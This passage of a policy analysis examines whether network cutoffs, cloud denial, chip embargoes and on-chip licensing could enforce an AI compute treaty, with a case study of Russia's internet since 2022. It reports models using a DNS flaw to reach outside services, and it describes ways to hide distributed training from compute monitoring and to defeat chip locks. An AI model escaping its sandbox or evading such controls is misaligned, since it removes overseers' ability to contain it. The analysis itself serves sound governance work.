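Cloud services are a harder case, because the companies that rent out AI chips also host newspapers, charities and messaging services. When the United States widened its internet exemptions for Iran during the protests of 2022, it allowed American firms to provide cloud services to people there. An AI agreement could keep such services available by forbidding only the rental of AI chips in bulk, since a news site needs hardly any.

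An AI agreement would also give the coalition its own reason to keep a target connected. Insiders who know of a secret training run need some way to report it, and remote monitoring of declared clusters needs a working connection. A coalition that disconnected a member over one violation could lose the ability to monitor the member's other data centres, much as RIPE NCC feared losing track of who was sending Russian traffic.

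### Companies that withdraw more than the law requires

Sanctions work through companies, which decide how much risk to take. *Sanctions and digital rights* (2023), a draft report by the internet freedom campaign group Access Now, collects cases from American sanctions programmes in which providers withdrew much further than the law required, which lawyers call overcompliance.

Companies risk much more by violating sanctions than by refusing customers they could legally serve. The Chinese firm ZTE faced a penalty of about $1.2 billion for breaking American sanctions on Iran and other rules, while a company that unnecessarily refuses an Iranian customer loses a small sale. Small companies have even less reason to pay for legal advice about a market they barely serve. An online service also depends on other firms, such as payment processors and login verifiers, and any one of them can make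 it unusable by pulling out. Access Now found that the American exemptions for Syria did little for this reason. People in Syria still could not pay for American services, and the Syrian government opened its own store with copies of foreign apps, which may not have been safe to use.

The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Sudan in 2017. Six years later, people there still had trouble using Apple's and Google's app stores, and most paid services were unavailable. Access Now accepts that more research is needed on Sudan and that companies may have other reasons to avoid a market. Sudan is poor, so some companies might have stayed away anyway.

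Russia offers clearer evidence, because the companies had been serving the customers they dropped. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the newsletter service Mailchimp cut off Russian accounts, including those of human rights groups and independent media that opposed the war. Access Now and a partner organisation asked for an exception, and months later the company announced a channel for appeals. By June 2023 Access Now knew of only two organisations it had helped. One recovered its account, and the other could only download its subscriber list. Slack also disconnected Russian groups, and the certificate company Sectigo stopped serving .ru domains, citing export restrictions. The US Treasury had issued a general licence in April 2022 that exempted internet communication services from the sanctions on Russia, but many companies still withheld their services.

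The problem extends to the internet's own infrastructure. RIPE NCC told its members that in 2020 its bank stopped accepting direct payments from members in Iran and Syria because the bank was worried about its own compliance. Badiei describes a cable between Pakistan and Iran that has never carried traffic because the supplier refused to let its equipment be used for business with Iran.

Exemptions help most when they come at the same time as the sanctions. During the Iranian protests of 2022, a White House official suggested that Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, could get a licence to help Iranians get around their government's censorship. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, replied that it was too late because sanctions had always kept the company from putting equipment in Iran, according to ABC 17 News' *Cloudflare says White House asked tech firm to bypass Iran censorship*.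 GitHub, where programmers store and share code, restored its service to Iranian developers only after spending considerable time and money to get a specific licence from the Treasury.

Access Now's report collects cases chosen by campaigners and doesn't measure how often companies overcomply. But overcompliance recurs across several countries and kinds of company, and companies would have the same incentives to overcomply under an AI agreement.

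This objection therefore applies outside common infrastructure, and most strongly to cloud computing. Suppose a coalition forbids cloud providers to rent AI chips to laboratories in a non-party. A provider would have to distinguish laboratories and their fronts from universities and ordinary businesses. Closing every account from that country would be cheaper and safer. Chip exports are less exposed, since a few firms make most of the sales and each large sale brings in enough money to pay for a lawyer. Still, the problem is worse for broader categories, and the category in MIRI's draft is very broad.

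Overcompliance also weakens the sender's bargaining position. A sender that wants a government to stop a training run has to promise that access will return if the government complies. In Sudan, Washington lifted its sanctions and much of the access did not return. A government that saw this would have reason to doubt the promise. Overcompliance may make the threat a better deterrent before a violation, but afterwards the coalition needs a penalty it can lift. Access Now recommends temporary, renewable restrictions with exemptions for internet access built in from the start, and a coalition that wanted its offers believed would have good reason to follow that advice.

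Access Now supports some denials of technology. It backs sanctions that keep surveillance equipment and dual-use technology from Myanmar's military because they target particular abuses and the people responsible. A narrow ban on selling AI chips to laboratories that break a compute limit would be fairly similar.

### A shared list of blocked addresses

On the day RIPE NCC refused Ukraine, a group of internet operators and policymakers published a compromise. Its best-known advocate was Bill Woodcock, who runs Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet exchange points. Murphy (2022), in *ICANN bigwigs support sanctions on Russian domains*, counted 36 signatories. They included members of the European Parliament, a serving ICANN director and ICANN's first president, and ten Oever signed too.

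Woodcock and colleagues agreed that disconnecting a population is disproportionate. They pointed out that ICANN can only remove all of .ru or none of it. But they considered military and propaganda agencies legitimate targets, and proposed that the internet community agree on a list of those agencies' addresses and domain names that any network could choose to block.

Network operators already use shared blocklists against spam and malicious software. The sanctions list would go out as two live feeds. One would use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to share which addresses they can reach. A subscriber's router would receive the listed addresses in the same form as ordinary routes and follow a local instruction to discard traffic for them. The other feed, called a response policy zone (RPZ), would go to resolvers, the servers that look up domain names. If a name was on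 the list, the resolver would reply that it does not exist. Removing an entry would restore access almost at once. Woodcock (2022), in *The role of Internet governance in sanctions*, expected the feeds to be empty 99% of the time.

The group also considered a more forceful method, altering the signed records that RIPE NCC and other registries keep about routes. Many networks' routers obey those records automatically, so this would have been fast and precise. The group rejected it because it would also have affected networks that never chose to take part. If the records became a means of enforcing sanctions, networks that had adopted them for security might abandon them, which would make everyone's routing less secure.

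Other operators disliked the list as well. Randy Bush, a veteran network engineer, worried about "setting ourselves up as legislature, police, judge, and jury". Woodcock answered that operators do exactly that with spam and phishing every day. Mel Beckman, whom Hallgren (2022) quoted in the same discussion, asked what a propaganda agency was, and whether a political party might count as one. *Another proposal for "multistakeholder imposition of Internet sanctions" from Brussels/Hague* (Põder, 2022) argued that fighting spam was not the same as imposing sanctions. The critics had the stronger argument. Blocking spam is uncontroversial because nearly everyone agrees on what it is, and no such agreement exists about propaganda.

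By August 2022 the plan had changed. Woodcock presented it at the DEF CON security conference as the Internet Sanctions Project, and he now said operators' main difficulty was the lack of a machine-readable list of whom governments had sanctioned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Sanctions Impact Internet Operators*. The project would supply that list. Governments would decide who belonged on it, so operators would no longer have to agree among themselves. This removes much of Bush's objection, but it also gives up the community decision that was the point of the original letter. It is unclear what became of the project or whether any large network subscribed.

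The European Union's ban on the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022 suggests why operators might want such a list. The member states agreed on the ban within days, and it covered websites as well as television. The Dutch regulator named six sites, but internet providers could not tell exactly what they had to do or for how long, according to Bastiaan Goslings of RIPE NCC, who was speaking for himself on a panel (IGF 2022). Dutch providers seem to have blocked the names in their DNS resolvers, which users can avoid by changing a setting. A list would have told providers what to block, but customers could still have gotten around the block.

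A sanctioned network stays connected unless other networks stop carrying its traffic. The United States sanctioned MediaLand, a hosting company that served ransomware gangs, in November 2025. Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* (2026) found the company's network still hosting suspicious domains in the last week of January. Team Cymru has some interest in this finding, since it sells this kind of network data and its chief executive signed the 2022 letter. But others can easily check a network's activity.

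A blocking list would suit an AI agreement better than it suited propaganda in one respect. A compute limit is a number, and a treaty body could decide who had broken it, so engineers would not have to judge a laboratory's guilt. Networks in the coalition could then block the websites and addresses through which the laboratory sold its models, but this would not stop its training. The laboratory could also move its service to a large cloud provider, where it might share an address with thousands of unrelated sites. Operators would then have to block all of those sites or only the laboratory's domain name, which it could replace in an afternoon.

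## Which AI work a cutoff could stop

Whether a cutoff can stop a kind of AI work depends on what that work has to fetch from abroad, and some kinds need very little. Even cutting every cable into a country might interrupt a laboratory's training no more than blocking its websites would.

### Training on chips inside the country

A laboratory that trains on its own chips needs electricity, cooling, engineers, spare parts and a large stock of text. During a training run it needs almost nothing from the internet, because the heavy traffic passes between chips in the same building. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second for links inside a server and tens for links between servers. A home broadband line of 100 Mbit/s carries about a hundredth of a gigabyte a second (a byte is eight bits).

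Ordinary training is impractically slow over such lines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and was trained with about 235,000 updates. Over a connection that uploads at 60 Mbit/s, exchanging gradients would take about eight days per update, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years. Developers therefore put their chips side by side, so the gradients never travel over a cable that a foreign government could cut.

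OpenAI restarted training of its advanced models on 1 October 2026 with the internet blocked, after an eleven-day suspension, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. Experimental models had used a flaw in the DNS to reach outside services. OpenAI blocked the internet to keep its models from getting out, and its staff can still read papers and order parts. But a training run that can proceed when its own operator has blocked the internet can also proceed when a foreign government has.

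Denying spare parts would do more harm, though slowly. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, on 16,384 H100s, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly by faulty chips or memory. That is about one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. A restart fixes many faults, but some require a new chip, which a state under an embargo has to take from its own reserves.

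### Training on rented foreign chips

A laboratory that rents its chips abroad is far more exposed, because the provider can close its account and stop the run within minutes. Cutting the laboratory's internet link is a weaker measure, because the run is in the provider's data centre and can continue. The laboratory could not check on the run or collect the result until it found another connection.

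How much the laboratory saves depends on how fast it can copy its work home. Suppose its model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, which makes one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. On a fast data-centre link of 25 Gbit/s and on a 100 Mbit/s line, the copy takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ (25 × 10⁹) = 320 seconds

8 × 10¹² ÷ (100 × 10⁶) = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

A finished model can also be carried on a pocket-sized disk. Resuming an unfinished run elsewhere takes more data, because the usual training methods keep two running averages for every weight, often at higher precision. That might come to twelve terabytes, which would take about an hour to send on the fast link and eleven days on the slow one. A laboratory that expected to lose its account would make copies every night, so closing the account works best early, before there is a finished model to copy.

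### Training across several sites

A developer might spread a training run over several sites because no single place has enough electricity, or to keep each site too small for inspectors to notice. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt run, enough power for roughly ten million H100s, could use 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. A large country could lay all of that fibre within its own territory, where foreign carriers would not control it.

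The MIRI draft treaty tries to deal with small, hidden sites through its definition of a cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if someone has networked them to work on a job together. A developer therefore can't get around the limit of 16 H100-equivalents by splitting the chips between neighbouring sites and connecting them with a fast cable. Scher and colleagues explain that 25 Gbit/s is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so the rule would not affect homes and ordinary offices.

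At that speed, ordinary training is also too slow to be worth attempting. Each two-terabyte exchange of gradients for a trillion-weight model would take 640 seconds. With batches the size of DeepSeek-V3's, training on ten trillion tokens would take about 160,000 exchanges, or more than three years of communication time.

Newer training methods have made the 25 Gbit/s line much less useful. The best known is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and trains alone on its own share of the text for perhaps a hundred steps, ending with slightly different weights, θᵣ. It then sends the others only the total change:

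Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

The sites average these changes and apply the result to the shared weights, scaled by a factor α:

new θ = θ − α × average(Δᵣ)

The sites then all continue from the new weights. With one exchange every hundred steps, the total wait falls from three years to twelve days. The sites can also send less data in each exchange by sending only the largest changes, rounded, and saving the rest for a later round.

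This method loses some quality because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as using 1.5 times less compute, and extrapolates to about six times less at 10,000 sites. A developer can make up for that by training longer or using more chips.

### Recent results over ordinary links

Several groups have now trained models across distant data centres at a substantial scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than twenty times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary training. Models that Google trained both ways averaged 64.1% on its benchmarks with the new method, compared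 with 64.4% with the conventional one.

The technical paper behind that announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), adds two results that matter to a state under sanctions. If one site drops out, the others leave it out of the average and carry on, so cutting off a single site would deprive the run of little more than that site's work. And a run that combined two types of Google chip, with the slower ones trailing by 18% or more, did as well as one in which every site waited for the slowest. A country that can't buy new chips could still use its old ones alongside its better ones. The tests covered models of only up to 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

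Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to twenty participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and anyone with the hardware could join. Participants computed for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model's weights, compressed 146-fold, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests.

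Lidin and colleagues report a connection limit of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads per node, which is probably a limit per chip. A compressed update for a model this size is about two gigabytes, so fetching about seventeen of them in 70 seconds takes nearly 4 Gbit/s. Few homes have a connection that fast, but a business can buy one, and 4 Gbit/s is still far below 25 Gbit/s.

Home connections do work with a different design. Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-weight model, Pluralis-8B, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The 330 contributing machines were mostly consumer graphics cards on internet links of hundreds of megabits a second. Each held one slice of the model and passed its intermediate results, compressed about a hundredfold, to the next. Machines left the run 607 times without stopping it. The run reached 63% of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster.

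*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) splits long documents among machines and finds that uncompressed training is more than twenty times slower over 300 Mbit/s links than over a 100 Gbit/s network. With compression, the model matched one trained on the fast network, though it had only 800 million weights. *Orion-100B*, by the start-up Macrocosmos, announces a run at the scale of a hundred billion weights. It reports that when the company launched its project in June 2025, most researchers still thought such training over ordinary internet links impossible or too inefficient to matter.

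None of this is frontier training. By the rule of thumb for training compute, Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP and Covenant-72B about 4.8 × 10²³, the latter roughly half the MIRI draft's limit. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised runs. Internet runs were growing about twentyfold a year and frontier runs about fivefold, but Epoch doubted that the gap would close this decade because it was unsure that volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips. A government that can order its data centres to cooperate has less difficulty gathering chips.

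### How slow the links would have to be

If the sites can operate over slow links, a cutoff would have to leave them with extremely slow ones to stop the work. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a developer that has about two years to finish and hides its chips in groups of no more than 16 H100-equivalents, the largest that the MIRI draft allows without monitoring. The table shows the cheapest hardware, at different connection speeds, for a run equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training.

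| Connection at each site | Groups of chips | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $13 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | $19 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

At 100 Mbit/s the developer pays about three times what a central cluster would cost, and the price becomes prohibitive only below about 30 Mbit/s. A foreign government can't impose speeds that low on links inside another country. Rahman thinks that even a cooperative government would fail, since a fast line costs almost nothing next to the chips and there are too many broadband customers to check. Monitoring the traffic would not help much, because it is encrypted and amounts to less than 40 Mbit/s per site, and a developer could disguise its timing.

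On this model, a developer could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with two groups of H100s costing $1.6 million in total. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 4,706 groups and $3.8 billion, and the result would be equivalent to only about a fifth of that compute. Each group's limited memory forces the developer to overtrain a small model when the same compute could have produced a larger and better one. The estimates for the largest runs are shaky because Rahman fitted the efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion weights, then extended them to hundreds or thousands of copies. The 10²⁴ estimate is much more reliable because Covenant-72B reached about half that compute in practice. Rahman also works at MIRI and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness in its plan.

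The MIRI draft partly addresses this by also treating a group of chips as a cluster if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. That would catch the hardware behind the three slower connections in the table, which is 16 GH200s with 2,304 gigabytes or 50 A100s with 4,000. It would miss the two faster and cheaper options, which use 16 H100s and so are exactly at the limit. The clause about chips working on the same job would cover those in principle, but an inspector would have to find the sites and prove that they work together. Rahman puts more trust in whistleblowers, ordinary intelligence work and a register of chips, none of which involves disconnecting anyone.

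A network that crosses borders is easier to cut off. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged model updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American company that the US government could order to stop serving them. Pluralis-8B relied on a central service to admit new machines. A foreign cutoff could have stopped or at least delayed either project. But the method doesn't require an American storage company, and a state spreading a training run across its own territory would use its own servers.

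### Running models at home and selling them abroad

Running a model for domestic users needs even less from abroad than training does, because the weights sit on a local disk and queries travel over domestic networks. Only users who rely on a model in a foreign company's data centre lose service when the company stops serving them.

A network cutoff most directly affects the sale of AI services abroad. Foreign customers have to find the service, connect to it and pay for it, and the coalition could interfere with any of these steps. Blocking the traffic alone would be difficult because there is so little of it. Ten million answers a day, at four kilobytes each, come to 40 gigabytes, an average of less than 4 Mbit/s, which is less than streaming one high-definition film requires. Any relay in a third country could carry it. The sanction therefore depends more on whether customers and payment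 companies comply than on cutting cables. Losing foreign revenue could ruin a commercial laboratory but would have little effect on a military one.

### Foreign models, data and research

A state can easily get a foreign model if the developer has published the weights. Someone has to download them only once, which takes 22 hours or less in the example, or bring them in on a disk. A laboratory in that state can then adapt the model to its own purposes, even if its chips are scattered. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a method that does this over links of hundreds of megabits a second and matched or beat training without compression.

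A cutoff can stop a laboratory from using a model whose weights stay with the developer. The laboratory also loses the model's answers, which it could otherwise use to train a model of its own.

Training data is larger, but not by much. Ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes, which would fit on a couple of large hard disks or take 37 days to transfer at 100 Mbit/s. A laboratory that already has its collection can train on it for years. After a cutoff it could no longer gather new foreign web pages and program code itself, so its models' information about the rest of the world would gradually become outdated. That would matter much less for a model that writes code or designs weapons than for a commercial assistant.

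Research papers are smaller still, and a single student abroad could send thousands of them home. A disconnected laboratory would mainly miss things that are harder to send, such as conversations with foreign colleagues, help with foreign software and early news that a method works. The loss might be considerable if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, since a laboratory that learned of each advance a year late would need three times as many chips for the same work. But the loss would build up over years, and a coalition trying to stop a particular training run needs something that works in weeks.

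### Licences built into chips

All the measures so far leave a state free to use the chips it already has. A chip that works only with a current licence would change that. This is usually called offline licensing, because the chip needs no internet connection to check its licence.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which the chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licensing authority by any means available. The authority replies with a licence that contains the number, a usage allowance and a digital signature. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits at the factory. Each computation reduces the allowance, and when none is left, the chip blocks part of its own circuitry. Because the random number changes, the owner can't reuse an old licence or copy one from another chip.

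A disconnected state could still receive licences by post. It could not keep its chips running by taking them offline, because the authority stops them by withholding the next licence. How soon they stop depends on how much use each licence allows. If each licence covers a month of full use, a laboratory that has just received one can run its chips at that rate for another month.

In this design, every chip would have about 10,000 separate blocks that each check the licence, so an attacker would have to defeat them all. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would occupy about half a percent of an H100. An alternative puts the checks in a single guard processor inside a sealed case, which is easier to protect but gives an attacker only one thing to defeat. The cheapest option would adapt the performance counters that H100s already have. It is also the weakest, because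 engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can reach them.

No such chip exists yet. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed on-chip metering as needing further research and cited a finding that there were no working prototypes. It also cited an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. That is five and a half to eight years from when the companies start, and the millions of chips already in data centres would lack the feature. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in 2024. They thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. But fitting it requires access to the building, so the add-on could bind a member that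 accepted inspectors but not a state outside the agreement.

Determined governments might also break the locks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the realistic aim is to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. That helps against a state that wants to cheat in secret, but one that has openly left the agreement doesn't mind being seen to tamper, so the licence would only delay it. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could license every chip in the world. Koopmanschap and Barten found offline licensing in three of the eight schemes they compared.

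### What each measure reaches

The table assumes that the sender carries out each measure fully and that the state does not evade it. The last column is hypothetical because it requires chips that nobody makes yet.

| Activity | Network cutoff | Closing cloud accounts | Refusing new chips | Withholding models and software | Refusing licences to chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on its own chips | No effect on the run | No effect | Slow decline as chips fail and age | Slow loss of security and new methods | Stops it when the allowance runs out |
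| Training on rented foreign chips | Owner loses contact; the job may continue | Stops it at once | No direct effect | Little effect | Unnecessary, since the provider can close the account |
| Training across domestic sites | No effect | No effect | Slow decline | Slow loss of security and new methods | Stops it when the allowance runs out |
| Running models for users at home | Stops only models in foreign data centres | Stops only models on rented chips | Limits growth | Stops models that foreign companies run; downloaded copies keep working | Stops it when the allowance runs out |
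| Selling AI services abroad | Stops direct sales | Stops sales that run on foreign clouds | Limits growth | Little effect | Stops it when the allowance runs out |
| Obtaining foreign models, data and research | Slows it; disks still work | Little effect | No effect | Stops access to unpublished models only | No effect |

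## Whether outsiders can disconnect a country: Russia since 2022

A complete network cutoff would separate a country's laboratories from their foreign customers and from any chips they rent abroad. Russia is the best test of whether outsiders could impose one on a large country. Several foreign companies stopped or reduced their services to Russian networks in March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, and researchers measured what happened to the traffic.

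### How a route survives the loss of a provider

Suppose a country has one large network, A, which buys transit from three foreign companies, X, Y and Z. Each link can carry 100 Gbit/s. A announces its addresses to all three through BGP, and they pass the announcement on, each adding its own network number to the path, until a network in Brazil has received several routes to A. The Brazilian router normally uses the route that crosses the fewest networks.

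If X closes A's account, it withdraws its announcement. Routers that were sending traffic through X automatically switch to a path through Y or Z, usually within minutes. A's customers can still reach everything they could reach before.

Network A loses capacity as its providers leave. If its traffic peaks at 180 Gbit/s in the evening, three 100 Gbit/s links would be 60% full. Two links would be 90% full, and pages would start to load slowly. A single link could carry only 100 of the 180 Gbit/s, so video would fail for much of the evening, while most email would still get through. A loses contact with the world only when its last provider leaves, and even then it could buy a connection from any other network in the country that still had one.

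A probably also has a port at an exchange point abroad, where it swaps traffic directly with a few hundred other networks. A can normally reach only those networks and their customers this way, so the port makes some traffic faster and cheaper but doesn't replace transit.

*Internet Impact Brief*, Campbell and Gahnberg's second brief of March 2022 for the Internet Society, distinguishes three ways to refuse a country's networks. Companies that connect directly to those networks can end the relationship, as X did. Networks further along the path can discard route announcements that originate in the country, even if they have no direct dealings with it. Internet providers that serve homes and offices can also discard these announcements for their own customers only. In the first two cases, the target keeps a path to the internet unless all transit providers take part. In the third, it loses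 contact only with the customers of the providers that discard the announcements.

### What Cogent, Lumen and the London exchange did

Cogent, an American company and one of the world's largest transit providers, told its Russian customers on 3 March 2022 that it would end all services at 5 p.m. GMT the next day. It cited the sanctions and the uncertain security situation. In *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia*, an analysis for the network monitoring company Kentik, Madory (2022) thought it unprecedented for a transit provider to drop its customers in a country of Russia's size. Cogent's Russian customers included the state telecoms company Rostelecom, the fibre operator Transtelecom and two of the three big mobile operators, VEON and MegaFon.

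VEON and Transtelecom lost their Cogent service five minutes after the deadline, but Rostelecom and MegaFon were still using Cogent three days later. ThousandEyes' *Russia and the Global Internet* (2022), a report by another monitoring company, found Cogent directly upstream of Rostelecom more than twice as often in routing tables from 8 March as in those from 8 February. Cogent and Rostelecom were exchanging traffic in Frankfurt. Russian operators meet foreign carriers in Frankfurt, Stockholm and Copenhagen, so a transit provider can close its business inside Russia and still carry Russian traffic.

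Lumen, another large American provider, did much less than Cogent, though news reports often paired the two. Lumen stopped selling new services in Russia and ended one agreement with a Russian financial institution. It kept Rostelecom, Transtelecom and all three mobile operators as customers and remained the largest foreign transit provider to Russia. Madory thought Lumen might even be carrying more Russian traffic because Cogent had left.

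On 11 March 2022 the London Internet Exchange, LINX, disconnected Rostelecom and MegaFon. It told its members that it was complying with sanctions on people who owned or benefited from the two companies, and that it did not mean to block Russia from the internet. Both companies had little or no traffic at LINX and were already planning to leave, according to *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (Trusin, Bertholdo and Santanna, 2022).

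These measures were far weaker than headlines about Russia's disconnection implied, so Russia's experience provides little evidence of what a determined coalition could do. But it shows how much disruption the network can absorb without any central plan.

### What happened to the traffic

*How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?* (Aben 2022) used the LINX decision as a natural experiment. Aben, a researcher at the address registry RIPE NCC, tracked test connections that had always reached their destination through MegaFon's port in London. At about 16:00 UTC on 11 March, their routes began to change. Roughly a quarter kept entering Russia through MegaFon, and the rest switched to VEON, Rostelecom, Transtelecom or a fourth carrier, RETN. Some used other ports in London, while others went through the exchanges in Amsterdam and Frankfurt. Aben saw no significant change in whether the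 connections reached their destinations.

Speed did change a little. Before the invasion, delays on Rostelecom's and Transtelecom's networks were fairly constant through the day. Afterwards they varied with the time of day, which is a common sign of congestion, though Aben was not certain of the cause. Kazakhstan's main internet provider began to show the same pattern. Its users depend heavily on VEON and MegaFon to reach the rest of the world, and Madory had warned that Cogent's departure would also affect Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. So some of the congestion probably affected countries that nobody meant to punish.

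Trusin and colleagues collected the routes that networks shared openly at five exchange points and compared those from 19 February 2022, five days before the invasion, with those from 29 April.

| Exchange | Russian networks visible before | Gone by 29 April | Share of Russian networks gone | Share of Ukrainian networks gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3,749 | 117 | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| London | 2,886 | 109 | 3.7% | 19.0% |
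| Amsterdam | 421 | 62 | 14.7% | 10.4% |
| Seattle | 419 | 61 | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| São Paulo | 415 | 78 | 18.7% | 9.0% |

The average loss was 10.94% for Russia and 11.12% for Ukraine, where bombing and cyberattacks were damaging the networks. These averages are similar but mean different things. New Russian networks appeared during the same ten weeks, and the numbers of Russian networks and address blocks both ended higher than before the war. The average also weights each exchange equally, although the two that listed thousands of Russian networks lost fewer than 4% of them. One of those two was London, the only one of the five exchanges that the study found had disconnected anyone. Trusin and colleagues suggest that the missing networks may just reflect changes inside Russia, but they don't say how many would disappear in an ordinary ten weeks.

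Their data has larger gaps too. It omits private connections between networks. It also omits DE-CIX in Frankfurt, the largest exchange in Europe, which had many Russian connections but incomplete records. It counts networks without measuring speed, so a network that had lost half its capacity would look unchanged. The data ends in April 2022, and Aben pointed out that transit contracts typically run for a year, so some foreign carriers may have quietly let theirs lapse later. Russian telecoms companies may also have had trouble paying foreign carriers, as Madory expected, because their banks were losing access to the financial system.

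Even so, Russia stayed connected to the internet. According to Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026), many Russians were still using virtual private networks (VPNs) in March 2026 to reach services that their own government had blocked. VPNs carry traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, so Russians could use them this way only if the country's links abroad still worked.

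To disconnect Russia, a coalition would need every carrier with a link to the country to withdraw, including those in China and Kazakhstan. Working through only the few large networks that carry much of the world's traffic might not solve this, because some of them are Russian, Chinese or Indian, as Acharya, Chakravarty and Gosain (2018) found in *Few Throats to Choke*. A Western coalition could probably still make Russia's connection slower and more expensive.

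### Russia's preparations

The stated aim of Russia's 2019 "sovereign internet" law was to protect the country from being cut off by foreigners, according to Reuters' *Russia disconnected from global internet in tests* (2021). The law required operators to install state filtering equipment and gave the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, central control over the country's networks. Russia also built a national domain name system with its own copies of the root servers. Its Security Council had long regarded ICANN's control of the root as a threat, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia's "Sovereign Internet" Campaign* (2026). ICANN refused to delete .ru in 2022, so Russia never had to rely on those copies to keep .ru working.

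The same equipment lets the government control what Russians see. In February 2026 Roskomnadzor tested restricting YouTube by deleting it from the national directory, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control* (2026). Ukraine had wanted ICANN to use the same technique on Russian sites.

Russia's preparations go beyond the 2019 law. A 2015 law requires companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers inside the country, and Roskomnadzor has urged website owners since 2014 to use domestic hosts. After the invasion, Microsoft, Amazon and Google limited their cloud business with Russian companies, and Roskomnadzor began blocking some Amazon and Cloudflare services. Moscow has therefore already partly given up the services that a foreign government might threaten to withdraw.

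### What the tests showed

Roskomnadzor says it rehearses isolation every year, but it publishes little about the results. After the exercise of June and July 2021, unnamed sources told the newspaper RBC that Russia had successfully disconnected, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia ‘Successfully Disconnected’ From World Wide Web in Tests* (2021). Outage records kept at the University of California San Diego show no sign of this except a dip in unsolicited traffic from Russia around 5 July, according to a Slate article quoted in Slashdot's *Russia's 'Nonsensical, Impossible Quest' to Create Its Own Domestic Internet*. Operators may have rehearsed the procedure without cutting the links.

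The 2023 test ran for a few hours before dawn in early July. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, noted that the communications ministry called it a success. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2023) reported that the test interfered with the railways' communications.

The clearest evidence comes from December 2024, when Roskomnadzor cut parts of the North Caucasus off from the foreign internet. The disruption lasted about 24 hours in Dagestan and also affected Chechnya and Ingushetia. Users lost Google, YouTube, WhatsApp and Telegram, along with some services from Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, according to The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test ‘sovereign internet’* (2024). Most VPNs also failed, though TechSpot (2024) reported that some still worked. The central bank had considered the exercise risky enough to warn financial institutions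 a month earlier, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Ramps Up Internet Censorship*.

The report doesn't explain why Yandex services failed. A likely reason is that domestic websites often depend on login tools, databases or code hosted abroad, and a page can break when one of these is unreachable. So five years after the law, Russia could isolate a region for a day but could not keep all domestic services running there.

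Since then the government has relied more on turning the internet off selectively. *The Great Russian Firewall*, a study by the Polish research institute OSW, counts 69 local shutdowns in May 2025 and 655 in June. Officials usually justify them as protection against Ukrainian drones. In September 2025 a whitelist system began to spread to at least 30 regions. During a shutdown it lets through only approved sites, such as government portals, Yandex and several banks, and even a VPN can't get around it. The whitelist addresses a problem that the tests exposed, since earlier shutdowns had often paralysed services that the state wanted to keep.

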